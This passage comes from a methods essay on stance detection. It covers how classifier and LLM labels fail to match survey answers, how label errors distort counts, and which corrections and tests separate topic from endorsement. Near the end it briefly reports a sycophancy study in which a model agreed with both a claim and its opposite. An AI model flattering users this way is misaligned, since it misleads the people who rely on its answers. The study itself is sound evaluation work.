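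The researchers ran the model five times. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between documents rather than between runs, was above 0.99 for all three subjects. The correlations between the model's scores and the stakeholders' own answers were much lower:

| Subject | Correlation with the survey answer |
|---|---|
| Safety | 0.029 |
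| Rights | 0.176 |
| Explainability | 0.097 |

For safety, knowing the model's score would tell a researcher practically nothing about the stakeholder's answer.

Random error in the survey can't explain much of the weak correlation between text scores and survey answers. Such error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the share of the variation in the answers that is not random. If half of the variation in the rights answers were random, the correlation without that error would be 0.176/√0.5, or about 0.25, which is still weak. Systematic error is harder to rule out. If most respondents chose the top of the scale, there would be little variation for any text score to match. Stakeholders who reported high concern about safety also gave considerably more support to explainability, so the answers had some structure, although a respondent's answering habits will affect both answers.

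The model's scores may be a bad measure. The rights score correlated 0.177 with the survey's question on rights, but almost as strongly, at 0.162, with the question on explainability. This poor discriminant validity suggests that the score reflects how much a submission dwells on AI's problems in general.

Another possible explanation is that the scores measure something different from the survey. The prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the stakeholder was about them. A hospital association might write three pages on liability for accidents because the law will cover it, and be only moderately worried. Changing the prompt did not help much. A second prompt asked the model to predict the survey answers and included a definition for each point on the scale and worked examples, but the correlations were between 0.046 and 0.163. Either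 the submissions contain little information about how strongly their authors would answer, or the model could not find it. Having people score the same submissions could have shown which explanation was right, but the study did not do this.

The third reading is that stakeholders speak strategically, presenting themselves differently in public. To look for this, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina rescaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaged the three subjects, and subtracted the survey score from the text score. Business associations had an average gap of +1.00, so they voiced more concern in their texts than in their survey answers. Public authorities had a gap of −0.70, based on only 15 submissions. The gaps for academics, NGOs, citizens and trade unions were negative but could be due to chance.

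The gap is weak evidence that business associations exaggerate their concern to look responsible, though they might well do so. Because each score is relative to the other stakeholders, an association gets a gap of +1.00 if its text shows average concern and its survey answers are well below average. Long, formal position papers may also mention more risks than a citizen's paragraph, whatever their authors think. Most importantly, the survey answers were not confidential. Stakeholders gave them to the Commission in the same consultation as the texts, and the researchers collected them from its public website. The researchers do not treat the gap as a measure of strategic intent.

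The second reading has the most support because the first prompt explicitly asked about something else, though the scores may also be poor measures of prominence. The study covers only one model and one policy area, so a better model might do better. Still, it shows that a model's consistency from run to run is not evidence that its scores can replace a survey.

### Authors who label their own texts

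The comparison is cleaner when authors answer a question and comment on it at the same time, for the same audience. *X-stance* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2020) uses data of this kind from Smartvote, a Swiss website that asks election candidates the same policy questions and publishes their answers for voters. Candidates choose "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", and can add a comment of up to 500 characters. Vamvas and Sennrich collected 67,000 comments on more than 150 questions and labelled each one favor or against according to the candidate's answer.

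They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on these comments. On new comments about questions it had seen in training, its average F1 for the two labels was 76.6, compared with 62.9 for always choosing each question's most common answer. On questions it had not seen, it scored 68.4. Some of its most confident mistakes were on comments where a supporter mentioned only a reservation. One candidate answered in favour of completely deregulating shop opening hours but commented "Except Sunday", adding that Sunday should remain a day of rest. Another supported opening talks on joining the EU but commented that this was probably unrealistic within four years. BERT gave the correct label a probability of 0.001 for the first comment and 0.005 for the second.

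An annotator who saw only "Except Sunday" might well make the same mistake. Voters would not, because the website shows the candidate's answer next to the comment, so they read "yes, except Sunday". Similarly, someone who answers "yes" to the car ban might comment only that it is badly designed. In both cases, the survey answer gives the author's declared position, which the comment omits. It is weaker evidence of private attitudes, because candidates publish their answers to win votes.

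People can also label the meaning of their own posts. For *iSarcasm* (2019), Twitter users marked which of their tweets they had meant sarcastically, and three outside readers labelled the same tweets. The readers' majority label missed 26 of the 87 sarcastic tweets (30%), and 50 of the 111 tweets they labelled sarcastic (45%) were sincere. A stance classifier trained on such labels would reverse the stance of some authors. For example, a reader who mistook a sincere "The car ban will save lives" for sarcasm would count a supporter as an opponent.

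The results for emotions are worse, though the task is harder. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 Americans labelled the emotions expressed in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Outside annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these had 0.28. Five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.40. The mismatch can't be due only to hidden feelings, because the authors were asked what their posts expressed, not what they privately felt. An author may also mean to express pride but fail to convey it, in which case the readers' label may describe the text better.

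Little work on stance makes this comparison. *CoFE* (Barriere, 2022) describes comments from a European online platform for citizens' proposals, more than 7,000 of which carry the writer's own tag for or against the proposal. Outside annotators labelled another 1,206 comments that had no such tag, with an alpha of 0.69. The alpha therefore measures how well the annotators agreed with each other, not with the writers.

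### What agreement with authors can establish

Even close agreement with self-reports would not prove that a system measures endorsement, because it could be inferring people's views from texts on other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could guess the party of 3,511 self-declared Republicans and Democrats on Debate.org. From a single text, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.647, where random guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, it reached 0.750 on political texts and 0.742 on texts about religion. On Reddit, where they inferred users' parties from the partisan forums in which those users had been well received, it reached 0.799 on texts outside politics.

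The models relied on words that are associated with a party but aren't about politics, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". A stance model that used such correlations might label a post about repairing cargo bikes as favoring car bans because cyclists usually support them. The post doesn't express support for a ban, but the label would often match its author's survey answer and be counted as correct.

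People also knowingly post things that differ from what they think. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 American social media users, who on average agreed that their public and private opinions differed and that they felt inclined to conform. About 29% reported amplifying their opinions. One participant, afraid of being called antisemitic, had posted milder views about Palestine instead of calling for a ceasefire. A classifier that labelled the milder post accurately would still misstate that person's private attitude. The study relied on self-reports and did not compare posts with private views, so it can't show how often posts misrepresent what people think.

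Survey answers are an imperfect record of private attitudes. *Categorizing Topics Versus Inferring Attitudes* (Hobbs and Green, 2025) follows a long tradition in political science that treats an attitude as a range of possible responses and a survey answer as one draw from it. Many people have no settled view on a specific policy and answer with whatever comes to mind. Hobbs and Green argue that free-text answers are similar, because a respondent starts from a general attitude and picks one specific point to convey it. A classifier can therefore label the point correctly without identifying the attitude. A parent who complains about homeschooling may be expressing a general attitude this way, or may just be tired. Several posts and several survey answers from the same person would give a better comparison than one of each.

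These studies suggest that an explicit stance in a post is fairly good evidence of which side its author would take in a survey at about the same time, at least on polarised subjects such as masks and Trump. A post without a clear stance is poor evidence that its author is undecided, and people who never post provide no evidence. Of the 15,160 respondents with valid Twitter handles in the study by Joseph and colleagues, only 7,943 had ever tweeted. A researcher who wants to use text labels in place of a survey therefore needs to survey some of the same authors, on the same target and in the same weeks.

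The evidence is less direct for expressed positions. Readers agree closely when a position is explicit, and a classifier could often recover the author's declared position from the Swiss comments. But a text's label can be correct even when it differs from the author's survey answer. To identify labelling errors, researchers could ask authors both what position they meant a post to take and what they think themselves. The student paid to write (d), "Sign the petition for the car ban", could answer "for" to the first question and "against" to the second. If a classifier had labelled the post neutral, only the first answer should count as evidence that the label was wrong.

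## How label errors distort counts and comparisons

Researchers who label thousands of posts about the car ban usually publish an overall figure, such as the share of posts that endorse the ban each month. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a classifier that is often wrong about individual posts can still give nearly the right share. How much they cancel depends on the texts as well as the classifier, so the measured share can change when people start writing about a policy differently, even if support for it has not changed.

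### A rise in endorsement that never happened

Suppose texts fall into several types. Let π₁ be the true share of the first type and c₁ the probability that the classifier labels a text of that type favor, and so on for the others. Then:

observed share of favor = π₁c₁ + π₂c₂ + π₃c₃ + …

Dividing each count in the confusion matrix by the total for its true type gives the probabilities. Repeating the sum for every label gives q = Cᵀπ, where π lists the true shares, q lists the observed shares, and C contains the probabilities, with a row for each true type and a column for each label.

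Now suppose the council schedules a vote on the car ban. The share of local posts that endorse the ban is 10% in both the month before the vote and the month of the vote. Posts that only discuss it rise from 20% to 50% because more people are reporting the debate, and the rest are unrelated. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the endorsements as favor, but it also gives that label to 20% of the posts that only discuss the ban. It never labels an unrelated post as favor. The 20% error rate is realistic, since the best model in the Bluesky study by Rostami and colleagues labelled 19.2% of the users without a stance as supporters.

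| Type of post | True share, month one | True share, month two | Chance of a favor label | Adds to month one | Adds to month two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the ban | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9 points | 9 points |
| Only discusses it | 20% | 50% | 20% | 4 points | 10 points |
| Unrelated | 70% | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled favor | | | | 13% | 19% |

Measured endorsement rises by almost half, although nobody has changed their mind and the classifier treats each type of post as before. In month one, the classifier correctly identifies whether a post endorses the ban 95% of the time, which most researchers would consider excellent. Its accuracy falls to 89% in month two, but a researcher who validated it only in month one would not know. Precision for favor falls from 69% to 47%, so in month two more than half of the posts labeled as favoring the ban do not endorse it.

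### When error rates stay the same

The algebra is simpler with only two types, texts that endorse the target and texts that don't. Let θ be the true share that endorses it. Let s be the sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and f the false-positive rate, the share of non-endorsing texts that the classifier labels favor. Then:

observed share = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

The observed share is too high when endorsement is rare and too low when it is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true share at which the two kinds of error cancel, which in this notation is f/(f + 1 − s). In month one, the classifier wrongly flags 4 of every 90 non-endorsing posts, so f is 4.4%, and the errors cancel when 31% of posts endorse the ban. The count is therefore too high when true support is 10%, but if true support were 60%, the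 same classifier would report 56%.

If two groups have the same s and f, the false positives they share cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the observed gap is (s − f) times the true gap. Suppose 10% of posts from one neighbourhood and 30% from another endorse the ban. With month one's error rates, the classifier reports 13% and 30%, a gap of 17 points instead of 20. Equal error rates shrink a real difference but cannot create one, whereas the unequal rates in the two-month example did.

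### The standard correction

Solving the equation for θ gives the standard correction:

true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for studies in which a language model grades answers. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails when s equals f, because the classifier then flags endorsing and non-endorsing texts at the same rate, so its labels carry no information about the true share of endorsing texts.

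In month one, the correction gives (13 − 4.4)/(90 − 4.4), or 10%, which is correct. A researcher who reuses the same rates in month two gets (19 − 4.4)/(90 − 4.4), or 17%. The corrected figures show a seven-point rise, which is worse than the six-point rise in the raw labels.

This happens because the 4.4% false-positive rate is an average over all the posts that don't endorse the ban. In both months, the classifier flagged a fifth of the posts that discussed the ban without endorsing it. Those made up 20 of every 90 non-endorsing posts in month one and 50 of every 90 in month two, so the false-positive rate rose to 11.1%. With that rate the formula gives 10% again, but the researcher can only learn the new rate by labelling posts from month two.

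The correction, which researchers sometimes describe as robust to changes in the data, is robust only to changes in the share of positive cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied that share between the hand-labelled data and the test data, and the correction's average error stayed below 0.007. A method that instead learned to translate a judge's scores into hand labels was off by 0.14 when the two shares differed most. The correction therefore still works in a month when more people endorse the ban, but not in a month when the people who don't endorse it write different things.

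### Correcting by type of text

The remedy is to apply the correction separately to types of text that the classifier treats differently. Here that means setting aside the unrelated posts, since the classifier never flags them. In month two, 60% of the posts are about the ban, and the favor labels make up 19/60, or 31.7%, of those. Among posts about the ban, the false-positive rate is 20% in both months, so:

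- the corrected share among posts about the ban is (31.7 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 16.7%
- the share among all posts is 16.7% × 60% = 10%

In month one, 30% of the posts are about the ban, and the same steps give 33.3% × 30%, which is also 10%.

| Method | Month one | Month two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Raw labels | 13% | 19% | +6 points |
| Correction with month one's rates | 10% | 17% | +7 points |
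| Correction by type of text | 10% | 10% | 0 |

This requires knowing how many posts are about the ban. Whether a post is about the ban is usually easier to classify than its stance. Where classifiers get this wrong, a researcher can estimate the whole matrix C and solve q = Cᵀπ for all the true shares at once.

The correction also requires choosing the right types of post. The 20% rate for discussion may be an average of different rates. Suppose the classifier labels as favor 30% of posts that report a supporter's view, like the mayor's claim (b), and 10% of plain notices, like the council vote (a). In month one, discussion is split evenly between them. In month two, reported support makes up 40% of all posts and notices 10%. The classifier then labels 22% of all posts favor, and correcting with the old 20% rate gives 14%. The researcher would also have to separate reported views from notices.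 The only general way to know whether the types are fine enough is to hand-label some texts from each period or group and check whether the error rates have moved.

### The cost of a correction

Corrected shares are less certain than raw ones, because the researcher has to estimate s and f from a limited number of hand labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share, where p is the observed share among n texts, m₁ is the number of hand-labelled texts that endorse the target, and m₀ is the number that don't:

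variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

If month two has a very large number of posts, and the hand-labelled sample from that month contains 200 posts that don't endorse the ban and 50 that do, the 95% interval for the share endorsing it is about 10% plus or minus 5 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, f, because nine posts in ten don't endorse the ban, so extra hand labels are most useful on those posts. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. Dividing by s − f magnifies errors when the difference is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, it multiplies any error in the observed share by five.

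*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to each arm of an experiment, with 48 hand-checked cases per arm. The resulting interval included zero, so it could not support a main result. More hand-checked cases would have narrowed the interval, but the correction would still have been valid only if the error rates from those cases applied to the cases of interest.

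That assumption can do a lot of damage. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge whether two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, had answered exam questions correctly. On biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers. For one of them, Mistral Large, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma 3's lead were:

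| Estimate | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

Correcting with shared rates increased the error, and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the result looked secure. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then ran from −63.5 to +52.8, which is too wide to be useful. Someone comparing support for the car ban in two newspapers would face the same problem if they measured a classifier's error rates on one newspaper and used them to correct the results for the other. They should first estimate s − f separately for each newspaper. If it is close to zero for either, no correction will make the comparison reliable.

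### Averages for groups on Reddit

Researchers also use stance labels to group authors or texts and compare the groups. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Oded (2026) used a classifier to label 2.7 million Reddit comments about the war between Israel and Hamas, posted between October 2023 and May 2025, as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. Among 1,057 hand-labelled comments, the classifier labelled 40 of the 309 pro-Israel comments pro-Palestinian (12.9%) and 30 of the 462 pro-Palestinian comments pro-Israel (6.5%).

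Such errors move the averages of the two groups towards each other. If a fraction a of the comments labelled pro-Israel are really pro-Palestinian, and a fraction b of those labelled pro-Palestinian are really pro-Israel, the observed gap is (1 − a − b) times the true gap. Oded corrected for this by inverting the part of the confusion matrix that covers the two sides. Comments labelled pro-Israel had an average score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 20.0, and those labelled pro-Palestinian averaged 14.8. The correction widened the gap from 5.3 to 6.8. Gaps in toxicity and emotional intensity grew by the same factor, about 1.29.

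Oded states two assumptions behind these figures. The first is that the error rates stayed about the same over 20 months, although the events and the language of the debate changed. The second is that the errors are unrelated to the outcome being compared, which would be false if, for instance, sarcastic comments got more upvotes and were also harder to classify. Oded therefore treats the raw gap as a lower bound and the corrected gap as an upper bound. This is reasonable only if both assumptions are roughly right. If errors depend on the outcome, the true gap could lie outside the bounds.

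Correcting an average, unlike correcting a share, also requires the fraction of comments under each label that truly belong to each side. That fraction depends on how common the two sides are. Of the hand-labelled comments that took a side, 40% were pro-Israel, but the classifier labelled 52% of the comments it put on a side in the full data as pro-Israel, so fractions estimated from the hand-labelled comments may not hold for the full data.

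The correction also leaves out the undefined comments, which make up 69% of the data. If the classifier wrongly assigned even one in ten undefined comments to a side, those comments would make up roughly a fifth of the 850,000 in the two groups. The same kind of error produced the false rise in support for the car ban. Oded did not apply the correction to the stance shares, which were 16.3% pro-Israel and 15.1% pro-Palestinian.

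### Combining model labels with a random hand-labelled sample

A researcher can avoid specifying types and error rates altogether by hand-labelling a random sample of the very texts being counted. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a share in two steps. They take the share of favor labels that the model gives to all the texts, and subtract the model's average error on the hand-labelled sample:

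estimate = average model label − average of (model label − hand label)

In month two, the model labels 19% of 10,000 posts "favor". If it also labels 19% of a random sample of 200 posts "favor" and people label 10% of them "favor", the model's average error is 9 points. The corrected estimate is then 19 − 9 = 10%. This calculation needs no assumption about why the model erred, but the basic method assumes that the sample and the other posts come from the same population, so the 200 posts have to come from month two.

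The benefit of adding the model's labels to the hand labels depends on the model. With 200 hand-labelled posts and no model, the 95% interval is about ±4.2 points in both months. Adding the model's labels narrows it to ±3.1 points in month one but widens it to ±4.5 in month two, because the model now mislabels 11% of posts and its errors vary more than the true labels do. A later version of the method, which Fiedler describes, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, and would narrow the month-two interval to about ±3.3 points. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this version is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

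Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extends the idea to regressions, such as whether older users are more likely to endorse the ban. It replaces each text's label with an adjusted one:

adjusted label = g + (R/π) × (y − g)

Here g is a second model's prediction of the hand label, based on the classifier's label and other information about the text. R is 1 if somebody hand-labelled the text and 0 if not, y is the hand label, and π is the probability of choosing that text for hand-labelling. Texts without a hand label keep the prediction. If the researcher samples 200 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.02, so each error in the sample counts 50 times. For a post with a prediction of 0.6 and a hand label of 0, the adjusted label is 0.6 − 50 × 0.6 = −29.4. That value is meaningless for a single post, but the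 errors average out across all the posts.

Posts can have different probabilities of being chosen for hand-labelling, as long as each probability is known and above zero. A researcher could hand-label one in ten of the posts labelled favor and one in a hundred of the rest, to concentrate effort where false endorsements are. Picking posts because they look interesting, or labelling until the money runs out, would invalidate the method.

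Egami and colleagues tested an adjustment that combines a model's labels with hand labels. They used 17 collections of texts that language models had labelled for emotion, hate speech and other properties, with 100 hand labels each. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate. The share estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With the adjustment, the average error was near zero and the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The typical size of the error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, its labels barely improved the estimate, with a typical error of 4.9 points with the adjustment and 5.0 for the hand labels alone.

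These methods do not identify which posts are mislabelled, so they do not help in compiling a list of named supporters. They also require the full set of texts from the start, so a researcher who hand-labels this year's posts cannot use these methods to correct next year's totals.

### When the hand labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the hand labels, not the model's, as the standard, so any error in the hand labels becomes part of the result. Suppose the annotators follow a rule like the one in SemEval-2016, which counts echoing somebody else's support as support, and a fifth of the discussion in both months consists of such echoes. They label 14% of posts favor in month one and 20% in month two. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning would both estimate this six-point rise, with valid confidence intervals for the share of posts that satisfy the rule.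 If the researcher wants to measure the posters' own positions, the rise is just as false as before the correction.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated less systematic mistakes. They generated 50,000 records with known true labels, had two simulated coders label 10% of them, and estimated a regression slope whose true value was 1. When they used the coders' majority vote as the hand label, the estimated slope was 0.41 to 0.85 too low, depending on the scenario, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting did not fix this because both coders tended to err on the same difficult records.

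The same hand labels gave an overall share within one percentage point of the correct one in every scenario. The coders' false positives and false negatives presumably cancelled out in the total but not in the comparison. So even if the corrected total matches an outside figure, the differences between groups may still be wrong.

Chew and Williams propose sending an expert some of the hand-labelled texts, again chosen with known probabilities. The expert's verdicts are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model. The expert can spend most of the time on texts where the coders disagree, but must also check some where they agree, because otherwise nobody would discover that two coders had both mistaken the mayor's claim (b) for the reporter's own view. In the simulations, this method removed nearly all of the bias in the slope.

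The expert's labels then become the standard. When Chew and Williams also made the simulated expert wrong 5% of the time, and more often for some records than others, the estimated slope was about 0.13 too low and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. Sampling more records cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares, and for endorsement the most likely shared mistake is a bad definition.

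### A judge that counted reports as errors

In 2026, Carson Rodrigues withdrew a published result because of an error with the same structure as the two-month example. The result concerned hallucination, meaning false statements by language models. Three language-model agents (a planner, a booking agent and an adviser) prepared a travel plan together, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In the other, called full broadcast, each agent saw what the other two wrote. GPT-4o mini then compared each output with six true facts and flagged any statement incompatible with them.

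A preprint from June 2026 reported that broadcasting raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues called this contamination, meaning that one agent's false belief had spread to its teammates. An unpublished revision with a rebuilt experiment found a rise from 0.289 to 0.554. But the judge also flagged an agent's statement that the booking record listed Lisbon while the task said Barcelona, because it mentioned the wrong city.

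Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, rescored 1,832 saved outputs from the revision. Three models from different companies decided, for each fact, whether the output asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed a wrong value to another source, asserted the correct value, or did not address the fact. The rate of mentions is the sum of the first two:

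mentioned = asserted + attributed

The same identity holds for the difference between the two conditions. For the agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of broadcasting was:

+0.1996 (mentioned) = −0.0208 (asserted) + 0.2204 (attributed)

The 95% interval for the asserted part ran from −0.046 to +0.004, so there was no sign that broadcasting made the agents assert more false things. Of the 50 outputs the planner and adviser wrote under full broadcast, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another agent or source, according to the majority of judges.

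Rodrigues also calculated how much reports alone could raise the rate. The planner and adviser wrote five of every eight judged outputs, and the wrong destination affected two of the six facts, the city and the airport. If each of their outputs reported both errors and adopted neither, the rate would rise by 5/8 × 2/6 = 0.208. The actual rise from reports on those two facts was 0.204. The slight fall in assertions came mostly from the booking agent, which asserted the wrong city in 96% of its outputs when working alone and in 80% under full broadcast. In the rest, it reported the conflict instead.

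The new version of the paper withdraws the claim of contamination and the claim that Rodrigues's own protocol avoided it. It does not show that the preprint's original figures were wrong in the same way, because those runs saved only the judge's summaries and nobody can rescore them.

The evidence for the new conclusion also has limits. The full-broadcast condition had only ten trials with the Haiku agents. No human has checked the labels, and the three judges could share a mistake even though they agreed well on what counted as an assertion (a kappa of 0.763). To check that the score could detect false assertions, Rodrigues compared teams with and without planted errors. The asserted rate was 0.12 higher with the errors, but 97% of that difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values. The check therefore doesn't show that the judges would detect a teammate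 adopting a wrong value. The prompts also asked agents to point out conflicts, which encourages reports.

Rodrigues later had two Claude models relabel the outputs with six prompts each, and assertions increased in one of the twelve combinations, by 0.025. In 40 new trials per condition, assertions fell by 0.051 if both judges had to agree on an assertion and rose by 0.016 if either judge was enough. When the agents ran on Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs asserted the wrong destination. Some adoption is therefore possible, but these increases are far smaller than the 0.265 measured with the original judge. Mentions rose in the new trials however they were counted, even after Rodrigues removed the prompts' requests to report conflicts.

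A stance study could publish the same breakdown by recording an author's own support separately from other people's support that the author reports. In the car ban example, the share of posts that mention the ban rises from 30% to 60%, with no change in endorsement and a 30-point rise in discussion.

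## Tests that separate topic from endorsement

Before anyone uses a classifier to count supporters, an evaluator can test whether it detects endorsement or only topic. The test uses texts and targets that a topic detector and a measure of endorsement would label differently.

The correct labels depend on the definition. Under reader inference, suppose the reader is a resident who sees the mayor's claim (b) in a newspaper. That reader would infer support for the car ban from the asserted benefit (c), the petition (d) and the mixed verdict (g), and opposition from the warning about shops (e) and the scornful question (f). The reader would infer neither from the council notice (a) or the mayor's claim (b).

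The crudest topic detector labels every text about the ban "favor". It finds all three endorsements but mislabels the other four sentences, so it scores 3 out of 7. On a sample where 90% of the on-topic posts endorse the ban, the same rule scores 90%, with an F1 for favor of 0.95 but a kappa of 0. Researchers can easily collect such a sample by accident, for example by searching for a campaign's hashtag.

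The following tests catch this rule and some subtler ones:

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-blind baseline | Whether a classifier sees the target | Texts and labels | Seeing the target improves the labels | The benchmark can't show that a model uses the target |
| Topic-only baseline | Whether a classifier sees the text | Targets and labels | Reading the text improves the labels | Guessing the usual label for each target works as well |
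| Negated target | The direction of the target | The text | The label depends on which side the target is on | The label follows the topic or the wording |
| Matched texts | What the author does with a claim | The topic and most of the words | The classifier distinguishes these acts | Which acts it takes for endorsement |
| Held-out topics | The topic | The definition, model and prompt | The method works on at least some new topics | It depends on cues from the old ones |
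| Functional test suite | The type of text | The correct label within each type | The suite found no weakness of that type | The specific weakness |

### Two baselines

The topic-only baseline, the reverse of the target-blind one, is given the target but not the text, so the best it can do is predict each target's most common label. In a study of the car ban alone, it would give every post the same label.

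Both baselines score almost as well as a full model on the SemEval-2016 tweets. Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, report scores of 69.2 out of 100 for BERT with the tweet and the target, 67.8 for BERT with the tweet alone, and about 67 for always predicting each target's most common label. A model that scores 69 on these tweets may use a more sophisticated method than either baseline, but the score isn't evidence that it does.

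A failure on these tests is therefore mainly evidence about the benchmark. Some texts reveal their stance without the target, such as replies that simply call a rumour false. A clear lead over both baselines also doesn't show how a model treats the mayor's claim (b).

A prompted language model can often guess a missing target. Instead of removing the target from its prompt, an evaluator can train a small classifier on the benchmark's texts and labels, without the targets, to see whether the benchmark can be solved without them. The evaluator can then test the language model by changing the target.

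### Changing the target

If the target changes from "the car ban" to "keeping the city centre open to cars", five of the seven labels should flip. The asserted benefit (c), the petition (d) and the mixed verdict (g) should go from favor to against, and the warning (e) and the scornful question (f) should go from against to favor. The council notice (a) and the mayor's claim (b) should stay neutral.

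Three imperfect classifiers would do as follows. The keyword rule is the one that labels a text favor if it contains "save lives" and against if it contains "ruin" or "badly":

| Classifier | Right on the original target | Right on the negated target | Right on both | Labels that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every on-topic text favor | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | None |
| Keyword rule | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | None |
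| Reads everything correctly, but takes the mayor's view for the author's | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | (b), (c), (d), (e), (f), (g) |

The keyword rule has the same accuracy on both targets, so an evaluator who compared only the averages might conclude that it handles negation. But it labels only one sentence, the council notice, correctly for both targets. Evaluators should therefore score each text on both targets together. They should also check the labels that should not change. The third classifier flips all five labels that should flip, and its flaw is visible only because it also flips the label on the mayor's claim, which should stay the same.

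Swapping in an unrelated target is a much weaker test for this purpose. If the target becomes "school uniforms", all seven sentences should be neutral, and any competent topic detector will label them that way. A better swap stays close to the topic, such as "the design of the car ban". This changes the correct label for (g) from favor to against, but a topic detector would treat the two targets almost the same.

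In *SSR*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained models on the SemEval-2016 tweets and then changed the targets of the test tweets in two ways. In one set of 3,978 pairs, they replaced the target with one the tweet did not mention, so the correct label was always "none". In a second set of 1,249 pairs, they negated the target and reversed the favor and against labels. Their model, SSR, was also trained to predict whether a tweet mentions the target and whether it expresses any stance toward it. The follow-up by Yuan, Zhao and Qin added a model called CRAB, which is designed to subtract the influence of the tweet alone from each prediction.

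| Model | Original target | Unrelated target | Negated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweet only | 67.8 | 32.0 | 17.6 |
| BERT, tweet and target | 69.2 | 47.1 | 17.4 |
| SSR | 71.4 | 59.7 | 17.6 |
| CRAB | 71.5 | 56.9 | 18.0 |

These figures can be compared within a column but not across columns, because the usual score averages the F1 for favor and against, and the unrelated-target set contains neither label. Training a model to detect whether the target is present helped a lot with unrelated targets and not at all with negated ones. Random guessing would score over 30 on the negated set. One would expect scores near 18 from models that mostly keep the original label despite the word "not".

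The models had not seen negated targets before testing, and BERT learned to use them to some extent when Kaushal and colleagues included them in training. Some of the negated targets were odd. Yuan and colleagues put "NOT" in front of names, as in "NOT Hillary Clinton", and changed "atheism" to "theism", but an agnostic might oppose both. An evaluator should write the opposite position in ordinary words and check with a few readers that the labels reverse.

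The same idea works on a model that tends to say yes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether a model agrees with whatever a user asserts by having the user assert both a statement and its reverse. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the reverse, so it had a stable preference, which a test of only the first statement could have mistaken for flattery. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93.2% of the time on average. A stance evaluator can ask "Does the author support the car ban?" and "Does the author oppose the car ban?" in separate requests. A classifier that answers yes to both for the council notice is reacting to the topic.

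### Matched texts

While the negation test changes the target and keeps the text the same, a complementary test keeps the target and varies whether the author endorses it or only discusses it. The texts in this second test should share as many words as possible, because classifiers easily pick up on words that happen to correlate with a label.

Burnham defines stance detection using textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes how McCoy and colleagues trained models, including BERT, on this task. When two sentences share most of their words, one usually entails the other, so McCoy and colleagues wrote test pairs that shared their words but had no entailment. The models' accuracy on these pairs fell below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators.

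The seven sentences about the car ban have only "the car ban" in common. A stricter set keeps an entire claim:

| Text | What the author does | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday's meeting will ask whether the car ban will save lives." | Announces | Neutral |
| "The mayor says the car ban will save lives." | Reports | Neutral |
| "The car ban will save lives." | Endorses | Favor |
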